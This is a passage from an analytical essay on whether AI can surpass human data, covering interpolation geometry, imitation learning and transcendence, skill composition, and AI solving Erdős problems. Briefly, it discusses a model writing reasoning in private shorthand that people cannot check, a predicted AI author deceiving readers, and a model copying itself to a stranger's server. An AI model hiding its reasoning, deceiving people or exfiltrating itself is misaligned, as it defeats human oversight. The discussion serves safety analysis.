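Whether an AI has left the human data distribution also depends on what "human data" means, which could be the texts that exist, the texts that people could write, or the range of human minds.

The narrowest reference distribution contains only existing texts. Nearly everything a base model writes falls outside it, since the model generalises from its corpus and rarely repeats it. A reference that includes every text people could write excludes nothing, because a person typing characters at random could eventually produce any text. To make it useful, one again has to set a threshold for how likely the text must be, and also state how long the writer has and whether she may use a library or an AI assistant.

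Premise 4 is about values, so the range of human minds seems the most relevant reference for it, but no corpus samples that range directly. People who write a lot are overrepresented, and everyone leaves out things they would be ashamed to publish. The range also includes people who could have lived but never did, with combinations of talent and temperament that have not yet occurred. A mind within this range can produce text far outside what people write.

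The reference distribution also needs a date. Most of what a chemist says today would be very improbable under any model of what people said in 30,000 BC, yet the chemist has much the same kind of brain. Humanity has left the distribution of its earlier speech while staying within the distribution of human minds.

### Between the training examples and beyond them

A geometric test is one attempt to avoid these choices. It treats every training example as a point in space and calls a new case interpolation if it lies among the old ones and extrapolation if it lies beyond them. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) examines the usual formal version, which counts a new point as interpolation if it lies inside the convex hull of the training data. On a line, the hull runs from the smallest value to the largest. For pins in a board,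 it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.

The test works reasonably well in two dimensions but fails in hundreds. A point falls outside the hull if it is more extreme than every training example in even one direction, and a high-dimensional space has an enormous number of directions. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) describes the same effect in terms of volume, which in high dimensions lies almost entirely near the boundary. The outermost 1 per cent of a ball's radius holds 3 per cent of its volume in three dimensions and more than 99.99 per cent in a thousand.

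Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem for points drawn evenly from a ball with $d$ dimensions. As $d$ grows, a new point almost certainly lies inside the hull of $N$ earlier points if

$$N > \frac{2^{d/2}}{d}$$

and almost certainly lies outside it if $N$ is smaller. The theorem describes a limit, so it gives only a rough idea for any particular $d$, but at 100 dimensions the threshold is about 11 trillion examples and at 200 it is about $6 \times 10^{27}$. Real images behave similarly. The team passed photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, through a trained network that describes each with 512 numbers. When they kept only 10 of these numbers, 90 per cent of the test images fell within the hull of a million training images. With 30 numbers, 1 per cent did. The networks in question classify new images well, so on this definition they extrapolate almost all the time and do it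 successfully.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that the result depends on the space in which the hull is measured. He trained a second network to compress the last hidden layer of small image classifiers, and found that four or eight dimensions were enough to keep their accuracy. In the compressed space, most test images lay inside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues had warned that compression can create this impression. For example, each corner of a cube lies outside the hull of the other corners, but some flat drawings of a high-dimensional cube put corners in the middle of the picture. Bonnasse-Gahot could answer that his compression kept what the classifier needed. He still agrees that the hull is the wrong test, because closeness to training examples predicted accuracy better than lying inside the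 hull did.

These were image classifiers, some of them very small, so the exact figures should not be applied to language models. Still, the dispute makes it hard to treat "inside human data" as a plain geometric fact. Closeness to human data is a better idea, but it requires choosing which features to compare. For example, a polite refusal in Icelandic is far from the same refusal in English as a string of tokens, but very close to it in motive.

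### Four hard cases

An ordinary new sentence leaves human data only in the sense that nobody has produced it before. Base models routinely write such sentences safely, so this kind of novelty is not enough to endanger a model's values.

Training can let a model prove a new theorem that its base model would practically never prove, even if the proof uses only standard methods. Suppose the proof takes 200 steps, all using textbook techniques, and one bad step ruins it. If the base model picks a workable next step 90 per cent of the time, it completes the proof about seven times in ten billion attempts. Training that raises the rate to 99 per cent per step lets it succeed about 13 per cent of the time. The KL divergence from the base model is only about 0.07 nats per step, but it adds up to about 14 nats over the whole proof. The result may look like a departure from human data, but the model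 has become superhumanly reliable at ordinary mathematics, and a mathematician could still follow the whole proof.

A model can reason correctly by a human method and still leave the human data distribution by writing in a private shorthand. For example, it might multiply 347 by 28 with the method taught in primary school but write the working in its own symbols. The text would be extremely improbable under the base model and a person could not read it, though the model's aims may not have changed at all. The shorthand still matters for safety because it removes one of the few ways people have of checking those aims.

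A human genius is by definition within the range of human minds, but her work may be improbable given everything written before it, and it may depend on concepts that her contemporaries struggle to follow. Einstein's papers from the few years after 1904 would count as far outside the distribution of texts written by then, yet his motives remained human. This counts against any simple rule that new ideas carry a mind away from human values. A defender of premise 4 can fairly reply that Einstein's motives came from his brain and upbringing, which his physics could not disturb, whereas a language model's character and skills are stored in the same weights, so training for results changes both.

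### The sense each premise needs

| Premise | What "superhuman" has to mean | What leaving human data has to mean | Where the meaning can slide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Imitation cannot go far beyond the people imitated | Able to do what civilisation does over centuries, or work of a quality no person can do | Arriving at concepts that are not in the data | From outdoing humanity's progress to outdoing any one person |
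| 2. Far-superhuman capability must come from optimising for outcomes | The same as in premise 1 | Learning from a signal other than imitation | From a new training signal to new behaviour |
| 3. More capability from outcomes moves the policy further from human data | Better at whatever the training rewards | A large statistical distance, or solutions the base model would practically never sample | From dropping human mistakes to adopting inhuman strategies |
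| 4. Humanlike values hold only near human data | No particular sense | Situations without precedent, reasoning people cannot follow, or a large statistical distance | From any of these to motives no person has |
| 5. Competition makes developers take the capability anyway | Whatever customers will pay for, including speed, numbers and reliability | The kind of departure that damages values in premise 4 | From demand for useful systems to demand for systems that can replace a civilisation |

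Premise 1 is strongest in Byrnes's version, which is about a closed system that must make centuries of progress with no human input. It fails if "superhuman" means only faster or more numerous, since anyone with enough computers can run many copies of an imitator at high speed. The distinction also matters for premise 5, because much of the commercial demand is for systems that work fast, cheaply and without errors. A company could meet a good deal of that demand without building anything that passes the closed-system test.

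The shift in meaning between premises 3 and 4 is a more serious problem. An increase in KL divergence supports the conclusion only if KL divergence is also the kind of distance that erodes values, and both the primes example and the rare copying to a stranger's server suggest that it often isn't. One could repair the argument by defining "near human data" as having motives that some person has. Premise 4 would then be true by definition, but premise 3 would have to claim that training for results gives models inhuman motives. That is a much stronger claim than that their outputs become improbable, and measuring KL divergence cannot establish it.

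## Whether an imitator can surpass the people it imitates

Given certain assumptions, a strict version of premise 1 is a theorem. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, consider a model that learns only to predict the answers of a group of experts, and they ask when it can outscore all of them. Suppose there are $k$ experts, and expert $i$ gives the answer $y$ to a question $x$ with probability $f_i(y \mid x)$. Each answer earns a reward, and $R(f_i)$ is the expert's average reward over a set of test questions. The model $\hat{f}$ achieves transcendence if

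$$R(\hat{f}) > \max_i R(f_i)$$

It has to beat the best expert in the group, so beating the average one is not enough.

### Why a perfect copy scores only the average

Suppose that one expert, picked at random with equal chances, answers each training question. The model with the lowest cross-entropy loss then reproduces the mixture of their answers, just as the ideal base model gave 77 the same probability as the people who wrote about the primes problem. Its expected reward is the average of the experts' rewards:

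$$R(\hat{f}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

A model that perfectly imitates a group performs at the group's average, which cannot exceed the performance of its best member. If three chess players find the best move 40, 50 and 60 per cent of the time, the model finds it 50 per cent of the time. More data or a bigger network wouldn't help, because the proof already assumes unlimited data and a model that can fit any function.

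The proof also assumes that the model samples its answers from exactly the probabilities it learned. In practice, people often change those probabilities before sampling.

### How a low temperature turns copying into voting

Generation software usually has a setting called the temperature, $\tau$, which divides the model's scores before the softmax:

$$\pi_\tau(i \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

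A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. A lower temperature $\tau$ raises each one to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales them, which makes likely answers even more likely. Near zero, the model almost always gives its most probable answer. If the model perfectly copies a group of experts, that is the answer with the most support among them, so sampling at a low temperature amounts to taking a vote.

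Suppose every player in a group finds the right move in a certain kind of position 30 per cent of the time. The players might scatter their mistakes evenly over four wrong moves, at 17.5 per cent each. Or they might choose one tempting wrong move 40 per cent of the time and three others 10 per cent each. A model that copies the group perfectly would then find the right move this often:

| Temperature | Scattered mistakes | One popular mistake |
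|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 32% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 5% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

For voting to pick the right move, that move needs more votes than any single wrong move, but not a majority. If a misconception is more popular than the truth, voting makes the model worse than the people it copied. It also matters who gets the answer right, because if the same 30 per cent of players found the right move every time, they would already be perfect and no model could surpass them.

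Zhang and colleagues prove that low enough temperatures produce transcendence exactly when a model that always chose its most probable answer would beat the best expert. This can happen even when the model learns from only one expert. If she knows the right answer but sometimes picks at random by mistake, the right answer is still her most common one, so a model that imitates her at a low temperature avoids those mistakes.

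Nobody has to tell the model which answers are right. At a temperature near zero, the base model in the primes example would always answer 77, as long as 77 was more common than any single wrong answer. RL often sharpens a model's answers in a similar way, but it needs a scorer. The example also shows that a policy can move far from human data even if it was trained only to predict.

### A chess model that beats its teachers

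To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues used a database of about a billion human chess games from Lichess to train small transformers, with 50 million parameters each, to predict the written record of a game one character at a time. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on players up to 1300, and a third on players up to 1500. The training data did not include board positions, the rules or the players' ratings.

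The team then worked out the Lichess ratings of three levels of Stockfish, a strong chess program, and had each model play 100 games against each level. A model forfeited if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 reached a rating of about 1500. They surpassed the players they were trained on only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

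Analysis of the model's moves suggests that its gain of up to 500 points came from making fewer blunders rather than from understanding something that the players it learned from did not. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 23 to 30 per cent. The estimated chance of winning rose by only about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by much more in a few positions. Weak players may play reasonably well until they lose a queen at the critical moment. Because they do not all lose it in the same way, a vote among them removes many of these mistakes. The model would still be expected to lose more often than it won against Stockfish's level 1.

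Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's failure to a lack of diversity. They suggest that a player rated 1000 can be thought of as a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that random mistakes alone don't explain the difference between players rated 1500 and 2000. They measured diversity by the entropy of the moves people chose, which is high when choices are spread out and low when everyone plays the same move. Entropy fell as the rating limit rose, which fits their explanation. However, they could measure it only in positions with more than 100 recorded moves, which are mostly openings and endgames, and positions with several good moves also have high entropy. The results would also fit a simpler explanation, that a small network playing from text alone can't get much beyond 1500 whatever it learns from. Training a larger model on the same games would help distinguish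 the two explanations.

The team also found that several language models answered reading-comprehension questions better at lower temperatures. This supports the idea that low temperatures remove errors, but it is not evidence of transcendence, because the experiment did not compare the models with the people who wrote their training data.

### Specialists who write about what they know

Real experts do not answer every question equally often, so the theorem's conclusion can fail even without a change in temperature. Suppose a lawyer answers 90 per cent of legal questions correctly and 20 per cent of questions about cryptography, and a cryptographer does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of both, each scores 55 per cent. If they write equally often about both subjects, a perfect copy of the pair also scores 55 per cent. But if each writes 90 per cent of the text on her own subject,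 the copy scores 83 per cent on each (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2).

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, turn this into a condition. Let $g(a \mid x)$ be the probability that a text on question $x$ comes from expert $a$, and let $r_x(f_a)$ be the reward she can expect on that question. A copy of experts $a$ and $b$ can surpass both only if

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_x(f_a) - r_x(f_b))\,(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x))\big] > 0$$

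Roughly, the people who write more about a question must also tend to be better at answering it. This is plausible for maritime law but less so for vaccines or the causes of inflation, which many people with strong opinions and little knowledge write about a great deal.

The paper calls this route skill selection, because the model takes each answer mainly from people who know the subject. The paper's term for removing scattered errors, as in the chess experiment, is skill denoising. In skill generalisation, the model combines knowledge from several experts to answer a question that none of them could answer alone.

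To test all three, Abreu and colleagues took a network of about 54,500 facts with the structure of Wikidata, an online database, and replaced the names with fictional ones, so that no model could have learned the facts in pretraining. Simulated experts, each with a different mixture of true and false beliefs, then wrote paragraphs of sentences such as "The place of death of Glimmerhold is Galadron Abyss." The researchers trained language models on these paragraphs and had them complete sentences about the true facts.

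In the denoising experiment, each expert had a 20 per cent chance of being right about any given fact, and the experts erred independently. A model trained on data from 100 of them answered more than 80 per cent of the questions correctly at temperature 0, but its accuracy stayed close to that of the individual experts at temperature 1. In the selection experiment, each expert knew only 1 or 10 per cent of the facts but wrote mostly about subjects she knew. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect.

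Generalisation was harder. A typical question asked which award the screenwriter of a certain film had received, when one expert knew who wrote the film and another knew about the award. The model could recall almost all the separate facts, and its training included 80,000 such two-step questions, each of which a single expert could answer. It still correctly answered only 34 per cent of the questions that needed two experts' knowledge, against 20 per cent for guessing the most common answer of the right type. Rephrasing the facts in more varied ways raised the model's score to 37 per cent. Having the model write the screenwriter's name before the award raised it to over 60 per cent. Abreu and colleagues point out that writing the name turns the task into skill selection, because at least one expert can answer each step.

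They also give a theoretical reason to expect generalisation. Memorising every two-step answer would take one entry per example, whereas chaining single facts would take only one entry per fact, plus a fixed overhead for the chaining. A learner biased towards the simplest solution will therefore chain facts once it has seen enough examples. With 80,000 examples and 54,500 facts, chaining should have been the simpler solution unless its overhead was very large. The 34 per cent result suggests that training does not reliably find the simplest solution.

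These experiments show that the three mechanisms work when researchers build the right kind of diversity into the data. They can't show how much of a real chatbot's ability comes from each mechanism, since nobody knows how independent people's errors on the internet are of one another. Abreu and colleagues note that their framework doesn't capture "skill discovery", in which a model acquires a skill that none of its sources had.

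### Predicting a person can be harder than being one

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, gives a reason to think that prediction could lead to discovery, which is that predicting text can be harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists numbers followed by their two prime factors, such as "77, 7, 11". The person who wrote it could have picked 7 and 11 and multiplied them. A model predicting the text from left to right sees 77 first and has to factor it. An ordinary computer can instantly multiply two primes that are hundreds of digits long, but nobody knows a practical way to factor the product on such a computer.

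Much ordinary text, like Brahe's journal, has the same feature to a lesser degree. An author may spend hours on a paragraph that the model has to predict one token at a time, with a fixed amount of computation for each. The model must also predict which mistakes people will make, which can take more insight than making them. Yudkowsky concludes that a predictor's intelligence isn't limited to that of the people it predicts. He adds that a model's training task is harder than being a human, so it would be surprising if the model ended up thinking as humans do.

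He is right about the training objective but, as Jan Kulveit, another safety researcher, replied, you can infer very little from the objective about what a system will actually learn. People have every incentive to predict winning lottery numbers but can't. Kulveit also argued that brains are predictors too, since they try to anticipate what the senses will report, a task that is just as unlimited in principle. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes the same comparison. In Kulveit's view, what a system learns depends on how it uses limited computation. Reproducing the thinking behind someone's systematic errors is often the most efficient way to predict them, and trying to predict random errors is seldom worth the computation. A model might therefore end up thinking quite like a person.

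Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, illustrated the gap between a task's difficulty and a model's skill with a version of rock paper scissors in which each player first sees an encrypted copy of the opponent's move. Playing perfectly requires breaking the encryption, which in a sense makes the game harder than proving Fermat's last theorem, but a model that wins a third of its games has learned nothing impressive. Similarly, predicting internet text perfectly would require vast intelligence, but a model can match GPT-4 with far less.

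Christiano agreed that a good enough predictor would become much smarter than people. But he asked whether a model does its most useful thinking before it writes the human words, to predict them correctly, or by writing them. One could compare asking the model to predict the outcome of a news story directly with asking it to predict what a person would write while reasoning step by step about the outcome. If the written reasoning gives better forecasts, part of the model's ability comes from copying human steps that work for the model for the same reason they work for people. He thought each method was better in some respects, and that copying human steps was more useful for most economically important work. He also expected AI to transform the world well before models became so good that human steps no longer helped.

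In the experiment with fictional facts, accuracy rose from 37 to over 60 per cent when the model wrote out an intermediate step, which is modest evidence for Christiano's view. Current reasoning models also work through problems in writing, which their base models learned to do from people. This makes premise 1 more plausible than it would be if models did most of their thinking in ways no human had written down. But a system that copies human steps can take more of them than any person has time for, and make fewer mistakes.

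A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* defended the AI researcher Yann LeCun's argument that errors accumulate over many steps when a model reads its own output. In a chess game, ChatGPT wrongly wrote that a queen had been captured and continued as though this were true, and its later moves stopped making sense. Another commenter pointed out that people also misread the board and then correct themselves. Whether errors accumulate depends on how often a model notices its mistakes, so this problem limits weak imitators but may not apply to good ones.

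### Asking for better work than anyone has written

A model can be more capable than its output suggests. A perfect predictor of players rated 1000 will play like them at temperature 1, however much it has learned about chess. Another commenter, titotal, imagined a future model trained on every human chess game. It might need a brilliant understanding of chess to predict Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, but it would still be learning human chess, and the chess engine Stockfish would beat it easily.

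Tom Shlomi answered that the order of the text matters. If each game record named the winner before listing the moves, a user could start a record by stating that White wins and get strong moves for White. This is clever, although White may also win because Black plays badly. Zhang and colleagues mention an existing system, Decision Transformer, that does something similar. It learns to predict sequences of actions along with each sequence's score, and users can then ask for a higher score than any in the data.

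In open-ended work, it is harder to ask for a result that nobody has achieved. In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues treat a language model as a predictor of which documents exist, and a prompt as evidence about which document the text comes from. When they gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it generated text that began by saying that unfortunately there was no single solution. This was a sensible prediction, since a document with that title probably wouldn't contain a full solution. When they changed the title to present the document as a technical report from ARC, a respected research group, the model generated an introduction that claimed a full solution and described what the report would cover. They could not tell whether this was the model's best attempt at a solution or just a prediction of how such a report would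 begin.

An imitator is limited by what the prompt can make believable. The better the work a user asks for, the fewer people could plausibly have written it. If no living author could do the work, an accurate model will predict that it doesn't exist, even if the model could do it. Stronger evidence that the work exists may cause a worse problem. Suppose a model estimates that a million documents claiming to solve a famous problem include one real solution by a person and ten by an advanced AI (the numbers are invented). At first, the most likely author is a crank. Once the prompt establishes that the solution is real, the odds are ten to one that an AI wrote it. The model would then predict what that AI would write, including anything the AI might have put there to deceive its readers.

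One alternative is to ask the model for a document from 2050, when people might have solved the problem. But a model trained only on past text may treat a future date as a sign of fiction. An earlier version of GPT-3.5 often classified newspaper articles dated after 2022 as inauthentic, though it sometimes classified the same article as authentic when it was dated 2100. Training on texts labelled with their real dates and web addresses might help. But a model that predicts the real future must also predict the AI systems in it. Hubinger and colleagues think the safest approach is to have the model predict humans doing difficult work in a world without advanced AI. They claim only that careful conditioning can reach "human-level and slightly superhuman capabilities".

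They also count RL with a KL penalty as a way to condition a model. The best policy under that penalty reweights the original model's answers by their reward, which has the same form as updating a belief on new evidence. So the line between imitation and optimising for outcomes is less sharp than premise 2 requires. A small amount of RL can work by drawing good answers from the distribution the model already learned.

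### How much of premise 1 survives

An imitator can be more reliable than any of the people it imitates, and it can know more subjects than any of them. Premise 1 is therefore false if it means that an imitator can't do better than the best of those people. Neither advantage requires a reward for good results, so the "therefore" in premise 2 does not hold for these forms of superhuman ability.

But the premise is about going "far beyond" people, and each mechanism has a limit. Voting can only choose the answer with the most support, so it will never find a move that no player considers. Selection can do no better on any question than the best person who writes about it. Generalisation can reach answers that no source has given, but in the one direct test here it worked about a third of the time when the model did not write out the steps, and the questions needed only two facts. Zhang and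 colleagues say that removing errors is not evidence that a model can devise solutions beyond a human expert.

Premise 1 is neither proven nor disproven for concepts absent from the data, which is the case that matters to Byrnes. Yudkowsky's argument shows that training would reward a model for finding such concepts, but not that any realistic amount of training would be enough, or that a user could get a predictor to write them down. In 2024, a commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* called the question academic because developers no longer train models only to predict human text. That is true of products, but the answer still affects how much developers have to rely on RL, and so how far they have to test the human prior.

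Capability that comes from imitation alone may be safer, but this needs its own argument. *Imitation learning is probably existentially safe* relies on the idea that training pushes an advanced imitator to be indistinguishable from a human. A model that outperforms everyone it learned from can be distinguished from a human, at least at that task. If it differs only in blundering less at chess, that is no reason to expect it to have unusual goals. But if it got its answers by predicting what an advanced AI would write, the safety argument would no longer apply.

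## New competence from combining human skills

A model that has learned chemistry from chemists and law from lawyers might do work that neither group can do alone. If enough useful combinations of human skills are still untried, an AI could become far more capable than people without having any skill that people lack. Premise 1 would then be false, and premise 2 would no longer follow from it. The evidence so far is mixed. Abreu and colleagues trained models that answered only about a third of the questions that needed facts from two experts, but in 2026 language models began to settle mathematical problems that had been open for decades.

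### More combinations than texts

The number of ways to choose $k$ skills from a list of $N$ is

$$\binom{N}{k} = \frac{N!}{k!\,(N-k)!}$$

and it rises very quickly with $k$. Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-Mix*, use a list of 1,000 skills as an illustration. They also estimate that RedPajama, a large public training corpus, has at most 50 billion sentences.

| Skills combined | Possible combinations | Sentences per combination |
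|---|---|---|
| 2 | 499,500 | about 100,000 |
| 3 | 166 million | about 300 |
| 4 | 41 billion | 1.2 |
| 5 | 8.3 trillion | 0.006 |

Choosing five of the 1,000 skills gives about 165 combinations for every sentence in the corpus. Unless an ordinary sentence uses nine or ten of the listed skills, the corpus can't contain every combination, so a model that handles most of them must handle some it has never read. No person could match that range. Someone who had mastered 100 of the skills could form only about one in 110,000 of the combinations.

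Counting doesn't explain why a model would learn to combine skills it never saw together, but Arora and Goyal (2023) offer an explanation in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*. They assume that understanding a short text takes a random handful of skills from a long list, and that a model's avoidable prediction errors closely track its misunderstandings. They also assume, based on earlier measurements, that making both the model and its training corpus ten times larger roughly halves the avoidable errors.

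If we join the texts at random into pairs, a model will make an error somewhere in a pair about twice as often as in a single text. But each joined pair exercises pairs of skills, much as a single text exercises single skills. A model ten times larger makes half as many errors, which cancels the doubling. It should therefore handle pairs of skills at least as well as the smaller model handled single skills, and another tenfold increase should extend this to groups of four.

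The theory leaves open what combining skills involves, and it covers only texts from the same distribution as the training data. It could therefore explain how a model understands a paragraph that mixes skills the way people's paragraphs do, but not how a model would find a mixture nobody had thought to try.

Yu and colleagues tested the idea on chatbots. They listed 101 skills found on Wikipedia, such as metaphor and red herring, and 100 topics, such as sewing. They then drew some skills and a topic at random and asked a chatbot to write a few sentences that used them all. In one test, GPT-4 had to combine a metaphor, self-serving bias, a statistical syllogism and everyday physics in a passage about duelling. Its duellist called his victory as certain as an object's fall to the ground and blamed any defeat on the terrain. The researchers tried the four-skill test themselves and took more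 than seven minutes per question on average.

In 2023, counting the best of three attempts, GPT-4 earned full marks on 94 per cent of two-skill combinations, 52 per cent of four-skill ones and 29 per cent of six-skill ones. Most other models of the time were failing at three skills. GPT-4 also graded the answers. Under stricter rules, which excluded common skills and gave no credit for explicitly naming a skill, it scored 12 per cent with five skills and 8 per cent with six.

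The table above can't show that those answers were new, because 101 skills and 100 topics make only about 8 billion combinations of five skills and a topic, fewer than the sentences in the corpus. Yu and colleagues relied instead on how rare the skills are. By their estimate, an average skill on the stricter list occurs in at most 1.44 per cent of sentences, and a topic in at most 0.22 per cent. If they occur independently, the expected number of sentences with a given combination of five skills and a topic is at most

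$$0.0144^5 \times 0.0022 \times 5 \times 10^{10} \approx 0.07$$

The corpus contains at most 7 per cent of the five-skill combinations. GPT-4 succeeded on 12 per cent, so at least two fifths of its successes were combinations absent from the corpus. With six skills, nearly all of its successes were absent combinations. Yu and colleagues checked independence only for pairs of skills. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data, and if that data was ten times the size of RedPajama, the five-skill argument would fail but the six-skill argument would still hold.

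Those scores are now out of date, and later research examines how models learn to combine skills and when they fail to. Training on each skill separately seems to help little with combining them. In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024), a model fine-tuned on texts that each showed one skill earned full marks on 87 per cent of single-skill requests, 15 per cent of two-skill requests and no three-skill requests. Khandelwal and Pavlick confirm in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* that newer models may still get a two-step question wrong even when they can do each step correctly.

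### Teaching a model to compose

Nobody can be sure which skills an ordinary language model learned in pretraining, so Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, invented skills that no model could already have. They wrote 25 functions that transform strings of characters and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. One function removes vowels, turning "sewing" into "swng", and another appends a string's mirror image, turning "swng" into "swnggnws".

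The researchers first taught the functions one at a time to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. They gave the model each function's definition and had it work out the output. They kept the correct workings, deleted the definitions and fine-tuned the model on what remained, so that it had to remember what each function name meant. They then split the functions into two groups and ran RL on problems that applied two functions from the first group in succession, rewarding only the correct final string and using no KL penalty. Finally, they tested the model on compositions of functions from the second group, which it had not been trained to compose.

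Reinforcement learning (RL) on single functions brought accuracy on single functions to about 90 per cent but left it below 25 per cent on two-step problems and near zero on longer ones. RL on two-step problems raised two-step accuracy to 64 per cent. It also raised accuracy from 5 to about 30 per cent on three-step problems and from 1 to 15 per cent on four-step problems, although the training included no problems longer than two steps.

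This is real generalisation, but accuracy falls quickly as problems require more steps. A model that applied each function correctly 80 per cent of the time would solve 64 per cent of two-step problems, and should then solve 51 per cent of three-step problems and 41 per cent of four-step problems. The trained model did much worse than that, perhaps partly because some functions make the strings longer.

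RL changed the model's mistakes as well as its scores. Before RL, more than half of the failures on three-step problems came from ignoring the composition, for example by analysing only one of the functions. After RL on two-step problems, the model never did this, and its most common mistake was to get a single function wrong. The gain carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 95, 14 and 18 to make 99, but only if the model already knew the basics of Countdown. A model that knew them solved 17 per cent of three-number puzzles without RL on the string problems and 35 per cent with it.

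For comparison, Yuan and colleagues had the model attempt the same two-step problems, fine-tuned it on its correct workings, and repeated the process. It reached only 15 per cent on two-step problems and never passed 2.6 per cent on three-step ones. This doesn't establish that imitation can't teach composition, because the model was imitating only its own few successes, which may have included sloppy reasoning that happened to work, and fine-tuning does nothing to discourage its failures. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that supervised training on compositions, by contrast, brought accuracy on two sets of four-step string problems to about 40 and 48 per cent, and that RL then raised it to about 50 and 61 per cent. RL without that preparation stayed below 3 per cent, even with twice as many training tokens, because the model so rarely found a correct answer.

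RL may also need a model that can already combine skills to some extent. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models learned to solve short arithmetic problems in a finite field, and RL then rewarded them for solving chains of three to five. The models improved a great deal if their earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two. Otherwise they didn't improve at all, although they had every separate skill. *Select and Improve* notes that this conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' result. Perhaps Llama had already learned a little about nested functions from the code in its training data.

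Results in more ordinary mathematics are similar. *OMEGA* (2025) used RL to teach models pairs of mathematical skills separately, and the models mostly failed when one problem needed both. Yuan and colleagues suggest that this was because the training never rewarded combining the skills. *Composition-RL* (2026) supports their explanation. It joins ordinary mathematics problems so that the answer to one becomes a number in the next. After RL on pairs, a model with 4 billion parameters scored 69 per cent on chains of three, compared with 40 per cent after RL on the original problems alone. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) found that models trained on Countdown could reuse what they had learned in expressions of unfamiliar shapes, though expressions with most of the work nested on the right-hand side remained difficult.

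The questions in the string and chained-problem experiments, however, specify what to combine and in what order, whereas an open research problem does not.

### The Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester lists online. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, presents a benchmark of 68 of them, which Bloom chose for their interest and difficulty from those still open in August 2026. An AI has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a formal language in which software can check every step of a proof. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 3 per cent, or about two problems, with one attempt and a budget of $300 per problem.

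The benchmark looked much less difficult two months later, when Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* page (2026) counted 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, by anyone and with any budget. Many of the solutions came from 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which OpenAI published together that month. Many of the manuscripts come with Lean proofs. According to The Next Web, OpenAI acknowledged that the results without a formal proof could contain errors, so those are unconfirmed until someone checks them.

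A Lean check can show that a proof is valid, but not that its method or result is new. On Christmas Day 2025, an undergraduate, Kevin Barreto, announced that a language model had solved Erdős Problem 333. Within hours, another user of Bloom's site pointed out that Erdős had published a solution in 1977. Epoch AI has a better safeguard against such rediscoveries in the benchmark. No proof of any of the 68 conjectures was known when Bloom chose them, and the tested models' training data ended in June 2026 at the latest. The models could still draw on existing methods, and they had an offline library of 476,000 pure mathematics papers during the test.

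The clearest evidence about methods comes from the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that the number can grow only slightly faster than $n$, and mathematicians generally believed him. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample.

The model borrowed its main tools from algebraic number theory, a long-established field that studies extensions of the ordinary integers, such as the numbers $a + b\sqrt{2}$ with whole $a$ and $b$. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, nobody had successfully applied those ideas to this problem before. The connection had some precedent, because Erdős's own best arrangement was a square grid, and counting its unit distances comes down to counting the ways to write a whole number as a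 sum of two squares. But the model didn't take its construction or its answer from earlier work, and the answer was the opposite of what most experts expected.

Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto called the proof "definitely an intimidating construction", and Tim Gowers of Cambridge wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation. Their comments appeared in a companion paper that OpenAI released with the proof, and Tsimerman has since announced that he is joining the company. The companion paper also gives a simpler version of the proof, and other mathematicians improved the result substantially within weeks. The result was well within human understanding, however the model found the construction.

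Four mathematicians, including Bloom, later borrowed techniques related to those in the AI's unit distance proof to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture. The conjecture is that if you add or multiply all pairs from a set of numbers, you can't get few different sums and few different products at once. For example, {1, 2, 3, 4} gives 7 sums and 9 products, while {1, 2, 4, 8} gives 10 sums and 7 products. They disproved the version for real numbers, but the version for integers is still open. Their own contribution was to adapt the techniques to sums and products and find a set that violates the conjecture. The AI's proof was original in much the same way, and mathematicians regard such work as good research when people do it.

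The Erdős problems may make recombination look more powerful than it is, though. Bloom began his list partly because he wondered whether modern techniques that Erdős never knew could solve many of the obscure ones. Most of the problems are also in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, which have proved easier for language models than other areas. Answering an old question with existing tools doesn't meet Byrnes's standard, which requires inventing something like linear algebra before anyone else has.

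### Finding the useful combination

There is also no sharp boundary between recombination and discovery. Every Lean proof is a sequence of steps that follow a small, fixed set of logical rules, so at that level of detail every theorem is a recombination of things already known. The distinction is meaningful only if recombination is limited to short combinations, and the length of a combination depends on what counts as one step.

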